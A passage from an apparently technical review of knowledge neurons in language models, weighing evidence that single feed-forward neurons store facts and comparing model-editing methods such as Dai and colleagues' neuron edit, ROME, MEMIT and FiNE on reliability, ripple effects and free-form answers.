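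Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero made the right answer more probable in 17 of the 20 cases, by between 0.3 and 24.3 percentage points. In two cases the probability hardly changed, and in one it fell by 2.1 points. Balogh's explanation is that the neurons promote function words. GPT-2 could continue "The capital of France is" with "the" or "a", and without neurons that favour such words, more probability is left for "Paris". This seems plausible for a model that receives only the start of a sentence. BERT also receives the full stop after the blank, so "the" is a much less plausible prediction.

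A further experiment suggests that the layer does little to recall facts by itself. For 160 factual prompts, Balogh summed the contributions of the roughly 3,040 neurons outside the routing group. The correct word ranked in the top ten by this total for only 18 prompts, mostly where the wording left few options, such as "second" after "300,000 km per". It was never in the top ten for the 15 prompts about capitals. For one of these, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd, compared with fifth in the full model. The answer must therefore have come mainly from earlier parts of the model, which could include feed-forward layers as well as attention.

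Routing is a poor explanation of the original results on BERT. Dai and colleagues found that facts with different relations shared almost no knowledge neurons, whereas neurons that do the same job on every sentence should appear for facts of every kind. BERT probably has such neurons too, because the baseline that selected neurons by activation alone found a substantial number shared between unrelated facts, but the attribution search excluded most of them.

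The different outcome in GPT-2 may be due as much to Balogh's looser selection as to the model. The routing result is therefore mainly a reason for caution about applying the method to one layer with one prompt per fact.

### Whether single neurons are the right unit

Many researchers think it is a mistake to treat each neuron as responding to one thing, as all four accounts do, because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Gemma-2 2B, for example, has 26 layers of 9,216 neurons, or about 240,000 in total, and it has probably learned more facts than that. It would have to use many neurons for several facts each, and perhaps spread each fact over many neurons.

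The usual alternative to studying neurons is to study the features that a sparse autoencoder learns, only a few of which are active at a time. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared such features with knowledge neurons using ParaRel facts in two Gemma-2 models. Removing the selected features from the residual stream after the feed-forward layer lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the effect of removing neurons. Another language model could also predict a feature's activity much more accurately than a neuron's.

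They then tested whether features and neurons were specific to their facts. They collected the units associated with five relations and gave the model 2,591 facts at a time, varying how many came from those relations. The features' average activation rose steadily with the share of relevant facts. The neurons' average activation was already well above zero with no relevant facts and changed little as the share increased.

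This is strong evidence that neurons are less specific, but comparing their effects with those of residual-stream features is not quite fair. The residual stream contains everything the model has computed so far, including the results of attention, so removing something from it should do more damage than removing a few neurons. Chen and colleagues also replaced the original activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which could itself have lowered some probabilities. Features of the neurons' own activations, which are a closer comparison, had somewhat smaller effects than the residual-stream features but clearly larger effects than the neurons.

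Features learned by sparse autoencoders don't always separate facts better than neurons do. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) tested whether one set of features controls which country a city is in and another controls its continent. The researchers replaced the values of the chosen features with those from a prompt about another city. If the continent features are separate, replacing them should make the model place an Asian city in Europe without changing the country it gives. The autoencoders did no better than the model's own neurons on this test.

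Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward neurons alone can't explain how a model expresses a fact, and that researchers need to trace the whole process, including attention. They propose studying larger structures called circuits, which are sets of components that work together to produce a behaviour, along with the connections between them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits can also be built from neurons. Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because they used a layer's outputs instead of the activations of the neurons inside it. Using the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Replacing integrated gradients with an attribution method that needs only one gradient calculation closed the remaining gap with learned features. About 200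 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were then enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons and selected by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas, one for saying a capital and one for saying "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron from the group for saying a capital switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

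In this circuit, several of the accounts hold, each for different neurons. The Texas group behaves like entity neurons, and the group for saying a capital behaves like relation neurons. One neuron in the group for saying "Austin" is described as responding to words that end in "un", which is closer to a word pattern. None of the descriptions contains the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. The model seems to put this fact together from parts it can also use for other facts, although 23 hand-picked neurons aren't enough to rule out a neuron specific to this fact.

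In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) make the best recent case for neurons. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features were nearly copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. In the later layers of the Gemma models, these near-copies accounted for 58% of feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest.

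The features that copied neurons were also the most reliable. When the researchers trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, copies of neurons usually made up most of the features that appeared in both. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 appeared in both, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. Most of the other features changed from one training run to the next, so it is doubtful that they correspond to anything in the model. The copies also mattered for behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of features that matched a known group of arithmetic neurons cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

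Shabalin and Piotrowski's automated tests suggest that neurons are about as easy to interpret as learned features when only the strongest activations are considered, but harder to interpret when weaker ones are included. A feature that copied a neuron was active only about a third as often as the neuron itself, so it may have captured only the neuron's clearest uses. This matters for ordinary text, where a neuron is more often moderately active than at its peak.

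Few features matched neurons in the early layers, where Yona and colleagues found their entity cells. The two results come from different models and are compatible, since a few hundred entity cells could exist among hundreds of thousands of neurons that are hard to interpret. But they suggest that entity cells are exceptions, and that the case for neurons is strongest in the later layers.

Single facts may be especially difficult for neurons to represent separately. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 specific two-word phrases, each of them rare. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with close to 0% for neurons. The link between Ireland and Dublin is about as specific as one of these phrases, so a neuron devoted to it would be surprising in a model of this kind. The figure for neurons rose to 20.1% in Gemma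 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, so narrowly specialised neurons may be more common in newer models than in BERT.

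## Whether the neurons are a reliable place to edit

If a few neurons store a fact, rewriting them should change the fact wherever the model uses it. Researchers have tried such edits since the first paper on knowledge neurons, both to correct models with little computation and to confirm that they had found the right neurons. The edits worked moderately well in BERT and badly in larger models. The best-known methods that reliably change answers rewrite whole layers, so their results are only indirect evidence about knowledge neurons.

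### The first edits

To change a fact, Dai and colleagues took its knowledge neurons and kept only those that fewer than 10% of the relation's facts had in common. They then replaced the output vector vᵢ of each remaining neuron with

vᵢ − t + 8t′

where t is the embedding of the old answer (the vector that represents the word in BERT) and t′ is the embedding of the new one. BERT scores each candidate word by how well its embedding matches the final vector at the blank. Adding the embedding of "Rome" to a neuron therefore makes "Rome" more probable whenever the neuron is active. Removing the old answer is a small part of the edit. If the two embeddings have the same length and are at right angles, eight ninths of the shift from "Dublin" towards "Rome" comes from the added vector.

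For each relation, the researchers sampled ten facts that BERT had learned and tried to replace each answer with a random one of the same type, such as another city.

| Result | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| BERT no longer gave the old answer | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| BERT gave the intended new answer | 34.4% | 0% |

BERT kept its old answer in just over half of the cases, and about 29% of the answers that changed became something other than the intended word. Random neurons are also an easy baseline to beat, because most neurons are nearly inactive on any given prompt, and an inactive neuron adds almost nothing to the layer's output, whatever its output vector contains. A fairer comparison would use neurons that are highly active but have little influence on the answer, like the baseline in the suppression test. If writing "Rome" into those neurons worked equally well, the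 edit would not be evidence that the knowledge neurons had contained "Dublin".

The researchers also tried to erase four whole relations. They set the output vectors of each relation's 20 most common neurons to zero.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise | Rise for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 107% | 1% |
| Citizenship | 28 | 38 | 37% | 4% |
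| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 128% | 4% |
| Place of work | 58 | 140 | 141% | 10% |

The effect is fairly specific to the erased relation, but it is smaller than the percentages suggest. If these figures measure how well BERT predicts the missing answer, a perplexity of 1,450 means it typically gave the right birthplace a probability of 1 in 1,450. BERT therefore had little knowledge of birthplaces or occupations to erase. For citizenship, which it knew best, the typical probability fell only from 1 in 28 to 1 in 38. Dai and colleagues chose these relations because they often involve sensitive personal information, and this fall is too small to count as erasing that information.

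### Results on larger models

*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares the knowledge neuron edit with nine other methods on T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters, and GPT-J, a decoder model with 6 billion. It uses three measures that have become standard. Reliability is how often the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt, and generalisation is how often it still does when the prompt is reworded. Locality is how often its answers to unrelated prompts stay the same. The table compares the knowledge neuron edit with ROME, which rewrites a whole matrix in one layer.

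| Method and model | Dataset | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons, T5-XL | zsRE | 22.51% | 22.70% | 16.43% |
| Knowledge neurons, T5-XL | CounterFact | 47.86% | 46.78% | 57.10% |
| Knowledge neurons, GPT-J | zsRE | 11.34% | 9.40% | 90.03% |
| Knowledge neurons, GPT-J | CounterFact | 1.66% | 1.38% | 58.28% |
| ROME, GPT-J | zsRE | 99.18% | 94.90% | 99.19% |
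| ROME, GPT-J | CounterFact | 99.80% | 86.63% | 93.61% |

The worst result is for GPT-J on CounterFact, where the knowledge neuron edit changed more than 40% of unrelated answers but produced the intended answer less than 2% of the time. The edit usually failed even on the prompt it was meant to change. Rewording the prompt lowered the success rate only slightly, since generalisation was almost as high as reliability in every case.

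Niu and colleagues cite these reliability scores as evidence that the neurons do not store knowledge. The scores do show that this edit is a poor way to correct a large model, but it may fail for other reasons. The formula could be wrong even if the neurons are right, because Dai and colleagues chose the multipliers 1 and 8 for BERT, and another model's embeddings and activations may have a very different scale. They also designed both the search and the edit for one-word answers.

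Later methods support this reading. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) introduces FiNE, which identifies the feed-forward neurons most relevant to a fact and then updates their weights. In GPT-J, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, FiNE significantly outperformed methods based on causal tracing, such as ROME, especially on locality. This is the best evidence that located neurons can be a good place to edit, though it doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

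### How ROME chooses and changes a layer

ROME stands for Rank-One Model Editing. Meng and colleagues chose where to apply it using causal tracing. Hase and colleagues give the example "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, which fell to 0.001 once the researchers had added noise to "The Space Needle". If restoring the original feed-forward output at one point raised it to 0.46, that point would account for about half of the lost probability:

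(0.46 − 0.001) ÷ (0.923 − 0.001) ≈ 0.50

The effect, averaged over many facts, was largest in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. ROME therefore edits the same layer in that range for every fact. In GPT-J this is layer 6 by default, regardless of which layer tracing identifies for a particular fact.

Let k be the list of the neurons' activations in that layer at the subject's last token, and let W be the layer's second matrix, so that the layer's output is Wk. ROME first searches for an output m that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix to

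W + (m − Wk)uᵀ

where u is a list of weights, one per neuron, scaled so that uᵀk = 1. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly m. For a different input k′, the output shifts by (m − Wk) multiplied by uᵀk′, so u determines which other inputs the edit affects. ROME calculates u using statistics from a large body of text, so that most other inputs are affected very little.

This update adds a multiple of a single vector, m − Wk, to the output vector of every neuron in the layer. Dai and colleagues' edit also adds one vector to neurons' output vectors, but it changes only about four neurons, and they build the vector from two word embeddings instead of calculating the change in output needed. ROME's higher reliability could come from either difference, so it isn't evidence that a whole layer is a better place to edit than a few neurons.

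Other methods differ in the same two ways. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. T-Patcher leaves the existing weights unchanged and adds a new neuron to correct each mistake.

| Method | What it changes | How it chooses the place |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues' edit | About four neurons | Attribution scores for each fact |
| FiNE | The neurons most relevant to the fact | A neuron-level search for each fact |
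| ROME | One whole feed-forward matrix | The same layer for every fact |
| MEMIT | Feed-forward matrices in several layers | The same layers for every fact |
| T-Patcher | One new neuron per mistake | Always the last layer |

Most tests of how well edits generalise have used ROME, MEMIT or similar methods. These methods do not select individual neurons, so their failures show that editing is difficult but are not by themselves evidence against knowledge neurons.

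### "The edit works, so the fact was there"

Researchers often treat a successful edit as confirmation that they have found where a fact is stored. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A localisation method picks out part of a model as the place where a fact is stored.
2. Researchers rewrite that part, and the model gives the new answer.
3. Rewriting a part of the model can change the answer only if that part stored the fact.
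4. The part therefore stored the fact.

The third premise is false. T-Patcher's new neurons changed the answer in 97% to 100% of cases in GPT-J, and a neuron that did not exist before the edit can't have stored the old fact. In *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025), researchers attached a single new neuron in each of three models and trained only its weights on 100 long pieces of text, each requiring an answer of about 100 tokens. They conclude that one neuron is enough for typical edits, and explain that it doesn't have to store the whole fact. Presumably it only has to redirect abilities the model already has.

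A weaker premise would still make editing useful as evidence. Perhaps an edit can succeed in many places but works best where the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues tested this for layers. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used causal tracing to measure how much each layer mattered for each fact. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit as

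(probability after − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

where both probabilities are for the false answer. An edit that raised it from 0.02 to 0.99 would score 0.99, since it achieved nearly all of the possible increase.

Contrary to the weaker premise, edits did not generally score higher at layers where tracing found more of the fact. The correlation between edit score and tracing result was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing result explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Knowing where tracing located a particular fact was therefore almost useless for deciding where to edit it.

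The first of these figures needs some care because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from the last layer's failures. Nearly every edit succeeded at the other layers, which left little for tracing to predict. But this is also a problem for the original argument, because an edit that works at almost any layer can't show where a fact was stored.

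The researchers also tried tasks and methods that left more room for variation. They used ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning to insert false answers, restore the answer the model gave under noise, and erase or strengthen facts. In a final task, they kept the noise from causal tracing in the prompt and trained the model to give the right answer anyway. This task, the most similar to tracing, produced the strongest relationship, but only with fine-tuning. Even then, adding the tracing result explained only about 3% more of the variation, and it never explained more than an additional 3.2% for any task or method. The main results also held for GPT-2 XL, for facts from zsRE, and when the researchers located facts by setting representations to zero instead of adding noise.

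Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. An edit to one layer may then override what the model has gathered in others. They admit this is puzzling, because rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that it matters where information enters. They conclude more cautiously that finding where a representation carries information about the answer, as tracing does, is a different problem from finding where an edit would be effective.

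Niu and colleagues accept the evidence but disagree with one of Hase and colleagues' conclusions, that a better mechanistic understanding of models "may not always translate" into knowing how to change their behaviour. They instead blame the focus on feed-forward layers, and expect that an account that includes attention will lead to better control. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Hase and colleagues also consider it unlikely that interpretability will never help with editing. The results can't settle the disagreement, since they show only that two ways of locating information failed to guide edits.

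The corresponding experiment for knowledge neurons would make equally strong edits to groups of neurons with high, medium and low attribution scores but similar activations. If edits worked better on neurons with higher scores, the search would at least be finding good places to edit. Editing random neurons in BERT fails, which suggests that the choice of neurons matters, but possibly only because the edited neurons have to be active.

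### Answers that should have changed with the edit

A model that has really replaced a fact should also use the new version when a question reverses the fact or depends on it indirectly. Niu and colleagues tested ROME edits on reversed sentences and synonyms. They counted an edit as successful if the answer it implied became more probable than the old one. On the edited prompts, the edits succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases.

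| Edit | Test | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's capital becomes Rome | "Rome is the capital of": Canada should beat Italy | 25.2% | 33.6% |
| Ottawa becomes the capital of Italy | "The capital of Italy is": Ottawa should beat Rome | 23.7% | 33.4% |
| Anaxagoras's field becomes linguistics | "Anaxagoras is a famous": linguist should beat philosopher | 52.4% | 58.4% |

The first test is somewhat unfair, because if Rome became the capital of Canada, it could still be the capital of Italy, and "Italy" would remain a sensible answer. But the scores are almost the same on the second test, which doesn't have this problem because a country normally has one capital. Before the edit, the model would presumably have rated "philosopher" as the more likely word for most philosophers, so the synonym scores mean that the edit carried over about half the time, not that the model was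 choosing at random between two words.

ROME is likely to fail on reversed sentences because of how it is designed. It changes how one layer responds to the subject of the edited prompt, which is "Canada" in the first test. The reversed prompt, "Rome is the capital of", doesn't contain "Canada", which is the answer the model has to produce. The edit should therefore have little effect there, since ROME is designed to leave unrelated inputs alone.

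Yao and colleagues ran similar tests on GPT-J and, for comparison, included IKE, a method that puts the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question uses another name for the subject | 37% | 28% | 89% |
| The question reverses the relation | 46% | 48% | 93% |
| The answer requires one more step | 51% | 53% | 55% |

For example, the edited fact might be that the engineer Watts Humphrey attended the University of Michigan instead of Trinity College. If asked which city he lived in as a student, the model should then answer Ann Arbor, not Dublin. ROME succeeded on only about half of such questions, but IKE did little better even though it puts the new fact in the prompt. Much of the failure on this test therefore comes from GPT-J's weak reasoning. On the other two tests, the model could use the new fact well when it was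 in the prompt, so the failures there show a limitation of the edits.

Researchers call these further consequences ripple effects, after *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, by Cohen and colleagues (2023). Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, summarise that paper as finding that editing methods generally fail to produce ripple effects.

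Ye and colleagues also explain why such failures should be expected. An edit specifies what the model should do on one prompt, and many models would satisfy it. One would treat Rome as Canada's capital in every context, while another would answer "Rome" to almost any question about Canada. Both would have perfect reliability, so testing on the edited prompt can't distinguish them. Which one researchers get depends on the editing method and the model. The knowledge neuron edit has the same ambiguity because it adds "Rome" to a neuron without limiting it to sentences about capitals.

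MEMIT edits often produce a result close to the second model. When Ye and colleagues asked about a different property of the edited subject, the edited models ranked the new answer above the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases. When they asked about the same property of another subject, the figure was 18% to 21%. An edit that made Cork the capital of Ireland could therefore also make "Cork" a likely answer to a question about Ireland's longest river. Yao and colleagues had found much less of this damage in GPT-J, where 87% of answers about the subject's other properties were unchanged after a MEMIT edit. The two tests used different models and questions, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

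In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with negation. They edited two chat models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using nine recent methods, most of them descended from ROME. In one example, the edit made English the native language of the French actor Danielle Darrieux. The model then also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods failed this kind of test on all four datasets. When the researchers instead used the negated sentence to make the edit, the models still completed the positive one with "English". Performance also dropped significantly when the researchers asked the models whether the new fact was true or false.

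Liu and colleagues compare these edits to adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an input to force a particular output. They argue that editing likewise searches for the easiest way to produce a word, and nothing in the process ensures that the sentence keeps its meaning. A more specific cause may be the structure of decoder models, in which the vector at "Darrieux" is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not", so an edit there can't take account of the negation. Later layers would have to correct for it, and models often handle negation badly even without an edit.

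This weakness may not apply to knowledge neurons, because Dai and colleagues find them at the blank, where BERT can already take "not" into account. FiNE's developers also say that their neuron-level search avoids focusing too much on the subject, and that ROME and MEMIT handle changes of relation poorly. Locating neurons may therefore help limit side effects, even if it can't show where the model stores a fact.

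### Tests closer to ordinary use

The standard measures make editing look more successful than it would be in actual use. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering datasets. They used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers, then asked the questions again and let the model answer freely. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the methods succeeded in only 38.5% of cases on average, compared with the roughly 96% usually reported. ROME averaged 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

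The difference comes mainly from how researchers score the answers. Many earlier studies used teacher forcing, which tests the model on each word of an answer after giving it the correct words before it. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model would have started with "Albert". Under teacher forcing, it still receives "Wilhelm" before it has to predict "Conrad", so it can get credit for most of an answer it would not have given. The next table shows how ROME's score in Llama-3-8b changed as Yang and colleagues removed this kind of help one step at a time.

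| How the researchers scored the answer | ROME's success rate |
|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, with credit for each matching token | 98.5% |
| The model writes its own answer, cut to the length of the correct one | 96.7% |
| The same, but another language model judges whether it is correct | 95.4% |
| The model also decides when to stop | 47.8% |

Nearly all of the drop comes from the last step. The edited models often gave the new answer and then continued, repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times or adding something irrelevant or false. Such an edit fails for most practical purposes, but it did change the fact. Adding instructions to the prompt helped the model stop and raised ROME's final score to 55.6%.

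Surrounding text can also worsen an edit's side effects. Yao and colleagues placed an edited statement before unrelated prompts, as might happen in an article. GPT-J then kept only 50% of its unrelated answers after a ROME edit and 60% after a MEMIT edit, compared with 94% and 97% when the prompts stood alone. Tests that use prompts without context therefore miss side effects that would be common in longer documents.

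In real use, corrections also accumulate. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the three models edited with ROME or MEMIT each answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. The average across all methods was about 9%, mostly because one form of fine-tuning averaged 40.5%. The edits also damaged unrelated answers, with locality averaging 21%. In a smaller test with five batches of 20 edits, later batches undid much of the first and became less effective themselves. Making all 1,000 MEMIT edits in a single batch worked better, but no arrangement reached 30% accuracy.

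These results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and editing may work better in newer ones. Ye and colleagues applied established editing methods to recent chat models and asked them complex questions in ordinary conversation. Many answers used the edited fact correctly, even with methods that had done badly on standard tests, and more capable models did better. Ye and colleagues attribute this to a modern chat model's ability to combine an edited fact with other knowledge. For example, when asked where Watts Humphrey lived as a student, the model can first write that he attended the University of Michigan and then work out that this is in Ann Arbor.

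This is encouraging for correcting models, but it makes editing even weaker evidence about storage. The edit only has to change the first, direct statement, and the model then derives the consequences by reasoning. Those consequences can therefore be correct even if the edit added a simple association between a name and a new word. Reasoning may also make facts harder to erase, since Elhelo and colleagues found that removing components did less damage when the model worked through a question step by step.

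Yang and colleagues did not test the knowledge neuron edit, and its low reliability in GPT-J gives little reason to expect it to still work after 1,000 edits. Newer methods that select neurons are a better guide to what such edits can achieve, but "few" is a looser term in that work. *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons* reports that only 1% of neurons contribute significantly to storing a given piece of knowledge. In BERT-base, 1% would be about 370 neurons, roughly ninety times as many as Dai and colleagues edited.

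*SCAN* (2026) applies neuron-level editing to long sequences of changes. It tests whether the new answer ranks first on the edited prompt and on equivalent prompts, whether unrelated answers stay the same, and whether the model keeps its general abilities, as measured by exams such as MMLU. The exams are a valuable addition because a small set of unrelated prompts can miss widespread damage. But even when the new answer ranks first, the text that follows can contain the repetition and errors that Yang and colleagues found when models wrote freely.
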